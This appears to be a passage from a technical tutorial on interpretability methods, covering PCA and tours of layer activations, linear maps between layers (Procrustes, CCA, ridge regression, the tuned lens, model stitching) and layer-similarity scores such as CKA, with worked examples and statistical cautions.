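Most two-dimensional views of a wide layer hide most of its structure. A random view of a layer with p neurons keeps, on average, a fraction 2/p of the squared distance between two points. For 512 neurons, a gap of 10 typically shrinks to about 0.6. If each cluster has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, two clusters that far apart overlap almost completely in a typical frame of the Grand Tour. The tour would eventually reach a good view, but this would take too long to be useful. Handles also become impractical, since there is one for every neuron.

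The usual remedy is to reduce the data with PCA and then tour the leading components, as *Casting Multiple Shadows* does. The tour can separate clusters that overlap in the first two components, but it can't show anything that PCA dropped.

If the inputs have labels, the analyst can use them to choose better directions. Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, replaced the overall principal components of image classifiers with class-specific versions. They used these directions to sort the images in a class from most to least typical and to follow how successive layers separate the classes. Directions for different classes are not generally at right angles, so Hoyt and Owen used QR decomposition to turn them into valid axes for a tour. Planned tours between such views were clearer than random ones, and they separated classes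 that overlapped in ordinary PCA.

Directions chosen using labels can separate the inputs used to choose them but may not separate new ones. When a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, some direction will separate almost any labelling of those inputs, even a random one. The analyst should therefore choose the directions using one set of inputs and plot another.

SVD alignment is difficult to apply to large layers and to networks with branches. Li and colleagues wrote out each convolutional layer as a single matrix, which was feasible for their small networks. A layer that maps 64 channels of 32 × 32 positions to an output of the same size would need a matrix with about 4.3 billion entries. Faster methods exist for computing the SVD of a convolution. Branches are harder, because the derivation assumes that each layer depends only on the one before it. Li and colleagues could draw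 each branch separately but left combining them to future research.

A transformer layer doesn't fit the derivation either, because its attention mixes tokens in proportions that depend on the text, so there is no single matrix A to decompose. But the layers share the residual stream's axes, so the analyst can reuse one projection at every layer.

### PCA on language-model layers

Recent studies of language models use PCA far more than tours, and many fit it separately at each layer. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, added a vector to a model's activations at one of ten token positions and asked the model which position they had changed. In each of the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models they tested, PCA showed the ten positions largely overlapping at one layer and forming distinct clusters at the next. The overlap alone would be weak evidence,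 since PCA might have missed a separation in the earlier layer. Zou and colleagues also ran K-means clustering at every layer, and its accuracy at recovering the position rose sharply between the same two layers.

The first principal component may simply track vector length. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) checks for this at layer 12 of Gemma 3 4B by correlating the first component with vector length and then repeating PCA with every vector scaled to length 1.

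Averaging before PCA is another way to remove irrelevant variance. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance among the averages, which is a much weaker claim than capturing 95% of the variance in the layer. Replacing the model's activations within those six dimensions with the averages for other counts changed where the model broke the line. Few PCA plots are accompanied by such direct evidence that the model uses the directions shown.

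Fitting one PCA to all layers at once makes their plots directly comparable. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) plots the paths of five groups of prompts in a shared plane for GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5, and the groups tighten with depth. But two components may capture less of the variance in some layers than in others. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) found that early layers spread their variance over more components than later ones. So the analyst should report the share of variance shown at each layer and also measure the tightening in the full space.

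Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, also stacked the activations from all layers before running PCA. In three Llama models, the points formed smooth curves ordered by depth. Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that transformers build their representations linearly and additively.

A random process can produce such a curve too. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that PCA turns a long random walk in many dimensions into smooth waves. The k-th component follows cos(πkt/n) over n steps and explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance, or about 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. Plotting these two against each other gives an arch. The residual stream is also a running sum. If each layer added its own random vector,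 the same one for every prompt, the points would still tend to follow a smooth path in order of depth, although the formula is only approximate for a few dozen layers. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) notes that apparent turning points in such plots can be artefacts of the same kind.

To see how simple a path would look by chance, a null control keeps the sizes of its steps but randomises their directions. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) applies this control to a different kind of path, made by vectors that store compressed text, and counts the components needed to explain 99% of the variance. For a model with 135 million parameters, the real paths needed 13.1 components on average and the random ones 14.7, so most of the apparent simplicity would be expected by chance. For Llama-3.1-8B, the real paths needed 82.8 and the random ones 51.3.

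## Fitting a linear map from one layer to another

An analyst can use the activations at two layers to estimate a linear rule for turning an activation vector at one layer into its counterpart at the other. A plot can suggest that the layers arrange their inputs alike, but it doesn't provide this rule. Let X hold the activations of n inputs at one layer and Y the activations of the same inputs at the other, with the rows in the same order and the columns centred. The analyst looks for a matrix W that makes XW close to Y. Methods differ in which matrices they allow, and a method that allows more matrices will fit any two layers better, even unrelated ones.

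### Orthogonal Procrustes

Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections. For two layers of the same width, it finds the matrix Q that minimises

‖XQ − Y‖², subject to QᵀQ = I,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries. If one layer is narrower, the analyst can add columns of zeros to it.

The solution takes one singular value decomposition. As Li and Scheidegger note, the squared error expands to

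‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. Because a rotation doesn't change the length of any row, only the last term depends on Q, and the smallest error comes from the largest trace. Write the SVD of XᵀY as UΣVᵀ. Moving the last factor of a product to the front doesn't change its trace, so

tr(QᵀUΣVᵀ) = tr(ZΣ), with Z = VᵀQᵀU.

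Z is a product of rotations or reflections, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The trace is the sum of the terms σᵢzᵢᵢ, which is therefore at most the sum of the σᵢ. It reaches that maximum when Z is the identity, which means that

Q = UVᵀ.

In this example, Y is X rotated by 90 degrees and doubled:

| Input | X | Y | XQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| B | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) | (−1, 0) |
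| C | (−1, 0) | (0, −2) | (0, −1) |
| D | (0, −1) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |

XᵀY has rows (0, 4) and (−4, 0). Both of its singular values are 4, and we can take U to be the identity and Vᵀ to have rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Q = UVᵀ is then the 90-degree rotation. Every row of XQ points in the same direction as the corresponding row of Y but is 1 unit too short, so the remaining squared error is 4. If scale doesn't matter, the analyst can multiply XQ by the best single factor, which is the sum of the singular values divided by ‖X‖². Here that factor is 8/4 = 2, and it reduces the error to zero.

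Procrustes ignores rotations and reflections, and with the extra factor it also ignores uniform scaling. It doesn't ignore a stretch along one axis.

### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds pairs of directions, one in each layer, along which the inputs' positions are most strongly correlated. The first pair, a and b, maximises the correlation between Xa and Yb. Each later pair does the same, but its positions must be uncorrelated with those along the earlier pairs.

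Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, derive the solution in two steps. The first is to whiten each layer, which means stretching it so that the inputs have variance 1 in every direction:

X̃ = X(XᵀX/n)^(−1/2),  Ỹ = Y(YᵀY/n)^(−1/2).

The second is to take the SVD of X̃ᵀỸ/n. Its singular values are the canonical correlations, in decreasing order, and its singular vectors give the corresponding pairs of directions in the whitened layers. This is the Procrustes calculation applied to whitened data.

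CCA whitens the data, so invertible linear maps don't change its result. Suppose we also triple the activations of Y's first neuron in the example, which moves input B to (−6, 0) and D to (6, 0). The best rotation and single scale factor now leave a squared error of 16 out of a total of 80, but both canonical correlations are still 1.

Whitening also gives a direction with almost no variance the same weight as the direction with the most. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* criticizes such scores for treating two networks that match only in their large principal components the same as two that match only in their small ones. Low-variance directions also make CCA sensitive to small disturbances in the data. A common remedy, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), keeps only the leading principal components of each layer before running CCA.

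### Affine regression with a ridge penalty

Affine regression allows any matrix W and adds a constant vector b. It minimises

‖XW + 1bᵀ − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where 1bᵀ adds b to every row. The second term is the ridge penalty, which discourages large entries in W. For centred data, b is zero and

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY.

The penalty helps when neurons are strongly correlated, because many very different matrices then fit almost equally well. It also shrinks the map. In the example, W is the 90-degree rotation multiplied by 4/(2 + λ). This factor falls from 2 at λ = 0, where the fit is exact, to 1 at λ = 2, where the squared error is 4 again. Analysts usually choose λ by testing several values on inputs left out of the fit.

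Regression treats its two layers differently. Applying an invertible linear map to X doesn't change the error, because W can undo it, but if the regression has a penalty, this holds only for rotations and reflections. Stretching Y does change the error, because a target neuron with ten times the spread counts a hundred times as much in the squared error. The error also depends on which layer is used to predict the other. If Y contains copies of all but one of X's neurons, X predicts Y perfectly, but Y may not predict the missing neuron at all.

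The usual measure of fit is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the target's squared variation about its mean. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the mean scores 0. R² can be negative on new inputs.

### How unrelated layers come to fit

Suppose an analyst has 500 inputs whose activation vectors at a 768-dimensional source layer are linearly independent. Each column of W then has 768 unknown entries and only 500 equations, one per input, so regression without a penalty can fit any target exactly. Even if the analyst shuffled the rows of Y, pairing each input's source activations with a different input's target activations, R² would still be 1. CCA's correlations can likewise all be 1 when both layers are this wide.

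Overfitting decreases only gradually as the number of inputs, n, grows. If the layers are unrelated and random, the R² on the inputs used for fitting is about 768/n, which is 0.5 with 1,536 inputs and still 0.08 with 10,000. Procrustes has less freedom but can also overfit. Random vectors in many dimensions have similar lengths and are nearly at right angles to each other, so a rotation can map a small set of them almost exactly onto another set.

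The analyst should therefore fit the map on one set of inputs and measure R² on another. For shuffled pairs, the held-out R² will be around zero or below. If the rows are tokens, the analyst should keep all the tokens from a document in the same set, because tokens from the same text resemble each other.

A shuffled control is still necessary. It repeats the entire procedure, including the choice of λ, on shuffled pairs, and can reveal that a measure of fit gives high scores to uninformative maps. Suppose one dimension of a layer has a very large average, as in XLNet, and the analyst fits an affine map to shuffled pairs without centring the data. The constant b will fit that average, so the map's predictions will point in nearly the same direction as the held-out targets, even though the predictions contain no information about the individual inputs.

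### Linear maps between transformer layers

In a transformer, neighbouring layers are easy to predict from each other because each layer adds to the same residual stream. The identity matrix, which predicts no change, is therefore a useful baseline, though it may work poorly at the very start of the model. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) used ridge regression to map each layer to the input embeddings and to the output layer. The first transformer layer sharply rotated the activations, aligning them with predictions of the next token instead of with the current token.

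Szablewski and Masiak used ridge regression to fit linear maps between the layers of Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. They collected activations for 250,000 tokens and used 60% of them for fitting, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Each map predicted a token's vector at one layer from its vector at an earlier layer, sometimes ten or more layers earlier. To measure how well a map predicted individual SAE features, they projected the true and predicted vectors onto each feature's decoder direction and computed R² for the tokens where the feature was active.

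Over short distances, many features had an R² above 0.95. Szablewski and Masiak interpret a high value as a sign that the stream carried the feature forward linearly, and a low value as a sign that a later layer created it. The fit was generally worse over longer distances and in later layers. Layer 21 was an exception, since its features were hardest to predict from ten layers earlier and easier to predict from further back. Szablewski and Masiak don't explain why.

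Their interpretation can be wrong in two ways. Each map uses only one token's vector, so a feature that attention copied from another token would look newly created. A feature that a later layer built as a linear mixture of earlier ones would look as if the residual stream had carried it forward.

They also used the canonical correlations ρᵢ to estimate how many dimensions the stream carries linearly:

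(Σρᵢ²)² / Σρᵢ⁴.

The result was 2,198 when predicting layer 10 from one layer earlier and 1,291 when predicting it from ten layers earlier. These numbers are hard to interpret alone because the formula measures how evenly the correlations are spread, not how strong they are. If all 2,304 correlations were 0.1, the formula would still give 2,304.

Szablewski and Masiak tested the map more directly by patching. They replaced the residual vectors at 5 of 256 token positions with the map's predictions and let the model continue. Predictions from ten layers earlier harmed the model's ability to predict text only 7.1% as much as setting the vectors to zero did, and predictions from fewer than five layers earlier harmed it less than 1.2% as much.

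A fitted map can also remove what a layer inherits from earlier layers. *ReSAE* (2026) fits a ridge map from each selected layer to the next, subtracts the prediction from the later layer, and trains an SAE on the remainder. The SAE's features then describe what is new at that layer, or at least what a linear map could not predict.

### The tuned lens

An early use of fitted maps in language models was the tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make the logit lens work at earlier layers. It applies an affine map to the residual vector h before the model's final word-scoring matrix W_U. Barez and colleagues write the resulting word scores at layer ℓ as

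W_U(W_ℓh + b_ℓ).

Training adjusts W_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction. *LatentLens* (2026) writes the map as h + Wh + b and starts W at zero, so before training the lens is the logit lens.

The tuned lens still has uses. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) used it to trace how a small model recalls "worst of times" after "best of times". The tuned lens made the relevant units readable from layer 3, about six layers earlier than the logit lens did. On image tokens, however, *LatentLens* tested four pairings of a language model with an image encoder and found that the tuned lens raised the share of interpretable readings by only 1.8 percentage points for one pairing and lowered it for the other three.

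A more basic problem is that training rewards the tuned lens for predicting the model's final answer, even at layers where the model hasn't computed it yet. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the tuned lens with the Jacobian lens on a multi-step question. Over successive layers, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then the answer, "red", while the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward. In the early layers, its matrix was practically the identity, and nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from b_ℓ, which is the same for every input.

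The two lenses also get their matrices in different ways. A regression gives weight to any direction correlated with the target, whether or not it affects the target, while the Jacobian lens measures effects directly. On the multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's directions for intermediate concepts changed the model's output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing those of the other two lenses.

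### Model stitching

Model stitching tests a map by running the early layers of one network, applying the map, and feeding the result into the later layers of another network. If the combined network performs well, the second network can use the map's output. Lenc and Vedaldi used this method on image networks in 2015, and Bansal and colleagues revisited it in 2021.

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), Chen, Merullo and colleagues applied the method to pairs of language models from the same family. They fitted affine maps in both directions to minimise squared error, with a penalty when the maps failed to undo each other. Going from layer 6 of GPT-2 small to layer 10 of GPT-2 medium gave a prediction loss of 3.08 (lower is better). The small model alone scored 3.07 and the medium one 2.77, so the combination was about as good as the small model.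 Going from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B gave 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36). The maps carried a lot of usable information, but not all the information the larger models use.

The training objective affects what a successful stitch means. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that training the map on the final output can be too lenient, because the map can exploit irregularities in how the second network makes decisions. Matching activations directly can be too strict, because it penalises errors in directions that the later layers don't use. A map trained on the output may also learn part of the task. To estimate how much, *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a randomly initialised network as a control.

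Analysts can also use a fitted map to move single directions between layers, but a direction that is added to activations has to be mapped differently from one that a probe uses to read them. Suppose the map leaves the first neuron alone and triples the second. Adding (1, 1) to an activation vector in the source layer then corresponds to adding (1, 3) in the target layer. A probe that sums the two source neurons has to weight the target neurons by (1, 1/3), because the second is three times larger there. The two rules agree for a rotation, which is one of its practical advantages. Chen and colleagues followed this distinction when they transferred SAEs, using the forward map for decoder directions and the backward map for encoder directions. They also transferred steering vectors, which they added to activations to change the language of a model's response. The vectors transferred from Gemma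 2 2B to 9B worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

### Rotations between separately trained models

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, tested whether a rotation is enough to match models that share no training. They used small language models, each trained on text in a single language, with 12 layers of 768 dimensions. For each pair of languages they had about 5,000 translated sentences, and they fitted the maps on 80% of them. The test was to map a new sentence into the other model and check whether its translation was the nearest vector by cosine similarity. These are the averages at the final layer over the language pairs:

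| Map | Translation is nearest | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.258 |
| Procrustes | 88.7% | 0.689 |
| Affine with ridge penalty | 81.4% | 0.439 |
| Small nonlinear network | 80.9% | 0.456 |

The more flexible maps had smaller errors but found fewer translations. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because these maps distort angles, which rotations preserve and cosine similarity depends on.

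They then fitted a separate rotation at each of 13 layers, counting the embedding layer as the first and always matching a layer with the same layer of the other model. Retrieval was most accurate in the middle layers, peaking at 98.1% at layer 8 for English to French, even when the candidates included the sentences used for fitting. But the match at that layer was far from exact. Across the four language pairs they examined, the norm of the leftover error was 0.79 to 0.93 times that of the target activations. Most of the error lay outside the directions in which the target varied most. Retrieval with a rotation can therefore find the right sentence even when much of the predicted activation vector is wrong.

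To test whether the target model could use the rotated vectors, Zhou and colleagues gave it prompts such as "The capital of France is" in its own language. They replaced the model's activations at the country's name with rotated activations from the English model for a different country. They counted a success if the other country's capital became more likely. This happened in 66% to 85% of cases across five languages, compared with 76% to 98% when the replacement came from the target model itself. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the English activations succeeded about half the time, and unrotated English activations succeeded less often.

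These results are good evidence that the rotations carry usable information, since Zhou and colleagues fitted them on whole sentences, not on this task. But a capital can become more likely without becoming the model's answer, and for each language they chose the starting layer that gave the clearest results. With the starting layer fixed at 2, the success rate from English to German was 79.7%, compared with 48.5% for random vectors. The affine map did worse because it made the activations too large, which raised the probability of both capitals, often more for the original one.

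### Applying one layer's probe to another

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a layer's activations. Applying it unchanged to another layer, with no fitted map in between, tests whether both layers represent the property in the same way. If the probe fails, the second layer may still represent the property in another form, so the analyst should also train a new probe on that layer.

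*Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to three Greek-tuned language models. Greek word order can vary without changing a sentence's meaning, and the probe had to distinguish the usual order from a less common one. Probes trained on one middle layer generally worked on the other middle layers. A probe trained on layers 20 to 31 scored below chance on several consecutive early layers, meaning that it ranked a random pair of sentences, one of each kind, the wrong way round more than half the time. The probe's weights also changed sign around layer 22.

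Zacharopoulos and colleagues conclude that late layers recode the uncommon order toward the usual one. They emphasise that the late probe labelled 99.3% of uncommon sentences as usual in those early layers. But it gave the same label to 98.0% of the usual sentences, so the 99.3% mostly reflects the probe's tendency to label nearly everything as usual. The below-chance ranking is better evidence of a reversal, but it doesn't establish that a direction in the residual stream reversed. The probe received only the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the activation vectors, and its training layers included some from before the change of sign. Zacharopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that confirming their account would require intervening on the model.

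### Good predictions that the network doesn't use

A linear map can accurately predict one layer from another even if the network does not use the relationship the map has found. Suppose that every French text in the dataset contains accented letters and no English text does. A regression could then predict the "French" direction at layer 20 from an "accented letters" direction at layer 10, even if the model recognises French by its vocabulary. Two layers can also share a direction that the network does not use, because whatever a layer writes into the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it. A probe could therefore work at both layer 4 and layer 20 even if nothing after layer 4 reads that direction.

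*Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) found a clear case of information that a linear readout could recover but the network didn't pass on. Small transformers were trained to take a number N, a base B and a digit position D and return that digit of N in base B. The textbook method is to divide N by Bᴰ, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by B. The models got 99.83% of new problems right. At the token for D, linear probes recovered N/Bᴰ with an R² of 0.96, which is consistent with the textbook method, but probes could also recover much of this information from the networks before training.

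Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions read from the D token with what they would have read in another problem. When the other problem had a different N or B, the quotient at that token also differed, but the answer never changed. When it had a different D, the models gave the other problem's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions therefore used D from that token and did not use the quotient.

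## Scoring which layers resemble each other

A similarity score is a single number that measures how alike two representations are. It doesn't show how to turn one layer's activations into the other's, but it takes little enough compute that analysts can calculate it for every pair of layers. They put the scores in a grid, with a row for each layer of one network and a column for each layer of another, and shade each cell by its score. Comparing a network with itself gives a grid with 1s along the diagonal.

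The highest score in each row suggests a counterpart for that row's layer. A bright block on the diagonal marks a run of layers that resemble each other. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith and colleagues found such a run in an image classifier that they had made eight times deeper by repeating its layers. More than half of the network closely resembled its last layer, which suggests that the extra layers did very little. Linear classifiers trained on successive layers supported this interpretation, since their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

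Other patterns come from where the analyst recorded the activations. In a residual network, Kornblith and colleagues saw a grid pattern, because activations recorded just after each residual addition resembled each other but those recorded inside the blocks did not. Plotting the two sets separately made the similarity between layers easier to see.

### How the scores work

Let X and Y be two centred representations of the same inputs. Linear CKA is

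CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every neuron in X and every neuron in Y. It also equals the dot product of the two layers' Gram matrices, treated as long lists of numbers, so CKA is the cosine similarity between those lists. It is 1 if the Gram matrices are proportional and 0 if no neuron in X correlates with any neuron in Y.

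CKA has several variants. Some replace the dot product between inputs with a kernel, such as the RBF kernel, which falls off with distance at a rate the analyst chooses. Others change the estimator, and some report the score as an angle, so 0.78 becomes about 39 degrees. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) shows that these variants give different outputs on the same data, so a CKA value means little unless the analyst names the variant. For large networks, *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* estimates CKA from small batches, which avoids holding every activation in memory.

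The Procrustes score, which Li and Scheidegger proposed, has a similar form:

s = ‖XᵀY‖\* / √(‖XᵀX‖\* ‖YᵀY‖\*).

Here ‖·‖\* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The numerator is the trace that orthogonal Procrustes maximises, and the denominator equals ‖X‖ ‖Y‖. The squared score is the share of Y's variation that X can reproduce with the best rotation and a single scale factor.

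CCA-based scores summarise the canonical correlations, usually by averaging them or their squares. SVCCA drops each layer's smallest principal components before applying CCA. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) averages the correlations, giving more weight to canonical directions that account for more of the first layer's activations.

CKA and the Procrustes score don't change when a representation is rotated, reflected or uniformly scaled. The plain CCA averages don't change under any invertible linear map. SVCCA is unchanged by such a map only if the retained components still span the same subspace. PWCCA can change even under rotation, because its weights depend on the individual neurons.

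### One stretch, three answers

Suppose layer X has rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and Y is the same layer with its first axis stretched by 3, so its rows are (3, 0), (0, 1), (−3, 0) and (0, −1). The matrices XᵀX, XᵀY and YᵀY are all diagonal, with diagonal entries 2 and 2 for XᵀX, 6 and 2 for XᵀY, and 18 and 2 for YᵀY.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA correlation | (1 + 1) / 2 | 1 |
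| Procrustes | (6 + 2) / √(4 × 20) | 0.89 |
| Linear CKA | (6² + 2²) / (√8 × √328) | 0.78 |

CCA gives a perfect score because the stretch doesn't affect it. The other two scores compare how far the inputs spread along each axis. The ratio of the spreads is 1:1 in X and 3:1 in Y, and the Procrustes score is the cosine similarity between (1, 1) and (3, 1). CKA squares the spreads first and compares (1, 1) with (9, 1), so the stretch lowers the CKA score more.

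The right score depends on what the analyst wants to know. A linear layer could recover the same information from both representations, so CCA's score of 1 is appropriate for that question, but not for whether the inputs are arranged alike. The stretch has left A and C three times further apart, while B and D haven't moved.

Copying neurons has the same effect as stretching. A layer with nine copies of X's first neuron and one copy of its second has the same Gram matrix as Y, so its CKA with X is also 0.78. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication can bring CKA arbitrarily close to zero for two networks that compute the same function. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can also lower CKA between otherwise identical representations.

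### Finding the same layer in two networks

Similarity scores can be tested on two networks that have the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Layer 4 of one network should plausibly resemble layer 4 of the other more than any other layer. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was the one at the same position. They left out the output layer, so guessing would be right about one time in nine.

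| Score | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, wide kernel | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, narrow kernel | 80.6% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |

These results made CKA the standard choice, but its advantage is partly specific to convolutional networks, whose layers can be too wide for CCA to tell apart. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on the 12 equally wide sublayers of Transformer encoders. Every score did better than chance, and mean squared CCA was among the best.

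The test also checks only the order of the scores. A measure passes even if it gives the right layer 0.95 and a wrong one 0.94, so passing doesn't show that two layers with a CKA of 0.94 do the same thing. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) compared a normally trained network with an untrained one and one that had memorised random labels. CKA was high between their early layers, even though the filters in those layers looked very different and were not equally useful for classification.

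### Chance similarity and the search for a best match

CKA is biased upwards when there are few inputs, as the simulated random layers showed. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a debiased version, which can take values from −1 to 1.

Taking the highest score in a grid of layer pairs adds another bias. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that deeper networks offer more pairs of layers, so the best pair scores higher by chance alone. Correcting each pair's score separately doesn't remove this bias, because the analyst still picks the highest of many scores that vary by chance.

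Their solution is a null control that repeats the whole search. The analyst shuffles the order of the inputs in one network, using the same shuffle at every layer, recomputes the grid and records its maximum. Repeating this a few hundred times gives a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled maxima exceed. If the real maximum s is above τ, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

and otherwise it is 0. With s = 0.6 and τ = 0.5, for example, the calibrated score is 0.2.

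Gröger and colleagues applied this to the claim that vision and language models grow more alike as they become more capable, using 1,024 pairs of images and texts and 204 pairs of models. Before calibration, the best linear CKA in each grid had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. Calibration reduced this to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for a score based on shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The chance level of that score depends on the number of neighbours, not on the width of the layer. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, unrelated layers share about 1% of their neighbours. In a simulation of random layers with 4,096 neurons each and 1,024 inputs, CKA would be about 0.8.

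Models that fail a CKA criterion may still agree on more than which inputs are neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two models can rank all the distances between inputs in the same order and still fail such a criterion, only because one model distorts the sizes of those distances.

Calibrating scores by shuffling is also less informative within a single network. It tests whether two layers are related at all, and two layers of the same network nearly always are, so a score above the threshold doesn't identify one layer as the counterpart of another.

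### A few points can decide the score

CKA gives most weight to directions with high variance. Nguyen and colleagues show that when one principal component dominates each of two layers, their CKA is approximately the squared cosine similarity between the inputs' projections onto those components. This is why a few unusual images could make long blocks of layers look nearly identical.

Outliers can also push the score down. Davari and colleagues derived what happens when an analyst copies a layer and moves some of the inputs in the copy ever further in one direction. If only one of n inputs moves, CKA approaches

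(1 / (n − 1)) × (‖x‖² / m) × √D,

where x is that input's original activation vector, m is the mean squared length of all the vectors, and D is the effective number of dimensions over which the layer spreads its variance. With 10,000 inputs, 100 effective dimensions and an input of typical length, the limit is about 0.001, although 9,999 inputs haven't moved. The Procrustes score has the same weakness, and its limit in this case is about 0.01.

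An outlier must move a long way to have this effect, but a whole group of points can have it by moving a much shorter distance. Davari and colleagues placed 10,000 random points in each of two separate 1,000-dimensional cubes and then moved one cube. The distances within each cube stayed the same, yet linear CKA soon fell below 0.2. They also moved single classes in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, choosing directions that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA dropped to nearly 0, although one linear classifier was still over 90% accurate on both versions.

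They then trained a network to change its CKA grid while keeping its outputs the same. Its accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% after they made all its layers look alike, and 85.4% after they made the layers look as different as possible. They also produced grids resembling a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. They plotted the last hidden layer of a network whose layers they had made look alike, and found that part of one class had moved far from everything else.

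This experiment shows that a network's behaviour can't be inferred from its CKA grid alone. But the CKA scores did reflect the geometry, because the training had actually moved the activations. Ordinary training doesn't optimise for such changes, and Davari and colleagues say that some of the problematic ones may not arise in many applications. They recommend using several scores and being especially careful with models whose training history is unknown.

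### Checking scores against behaviour

A good score should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and stay steady under changes that don't. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested both requirements on BERT. They first compared models that differed only in their random seed. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in its own model. CKA did better, placing the other model's layer 7 closer than layers 4 and 10 of the same model. With the Procrustes distance, the other model's layer 7 was closer only when compared with layers four or five steps away.

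CKA did worst on the other requirement. Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, until each score changed more than it would with a new random seed. They also trained a probe to classify sentence sentiment. Its accuracy started at 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Score | Components deleted before the score registers it | Probe accuracy by then |
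|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Squaring explains much of CKA's insensitivity to axes with small spread. Suppose a layer has spreads of 10 and 1 along two axes, and an analyst deletes the smaller one. CKA between the old and new layers is 0.99995, and the Procrustes score is 0.995. If a model stores sentiment along the smaller axis, deleting it removes that information but barely lowers either score.

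Ding and colleagues also measured how well differences in each score tracked differences in behaviour across many models. The average rank correlations on language tasks were 0.58 for Procrustes, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA, too close to determine which score to use. On a stress test involving numbers, none of the correlations exceeded 0.13.

A larger comparison found no overall winner either. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, ran six tests on 24 scores, using language, vision and graph networks. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Most of the tests use only the last hidden layer, but one asks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart. These are the rank correlations for two of the networks, where 1 is a perfect result:

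| Score | BERT | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Procrustes | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Linear CKA | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| SVCCA | 0.64 | 0.20 |

PWCCA orders BERT's layers perfectly but barely orders ResNet18's, so a score that works on one architecture is only weak evidence that it will work on another. Linear CKA is a reasonable default for comparing layers in both networks, preferably alongside the Procrustes score, which is more sensitive to small components.

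### Does each layer have one counterpart?

Picking the highest-scoring cell in each row assumes that every layer has a single counterpart. The layers can't all match one-to-one if the networks have different depths. When Kornblith and colleagues compared shallow and deep image networks, the deep networks' extra layers seemed to fall between the counterparts of the shallow networks' layers.

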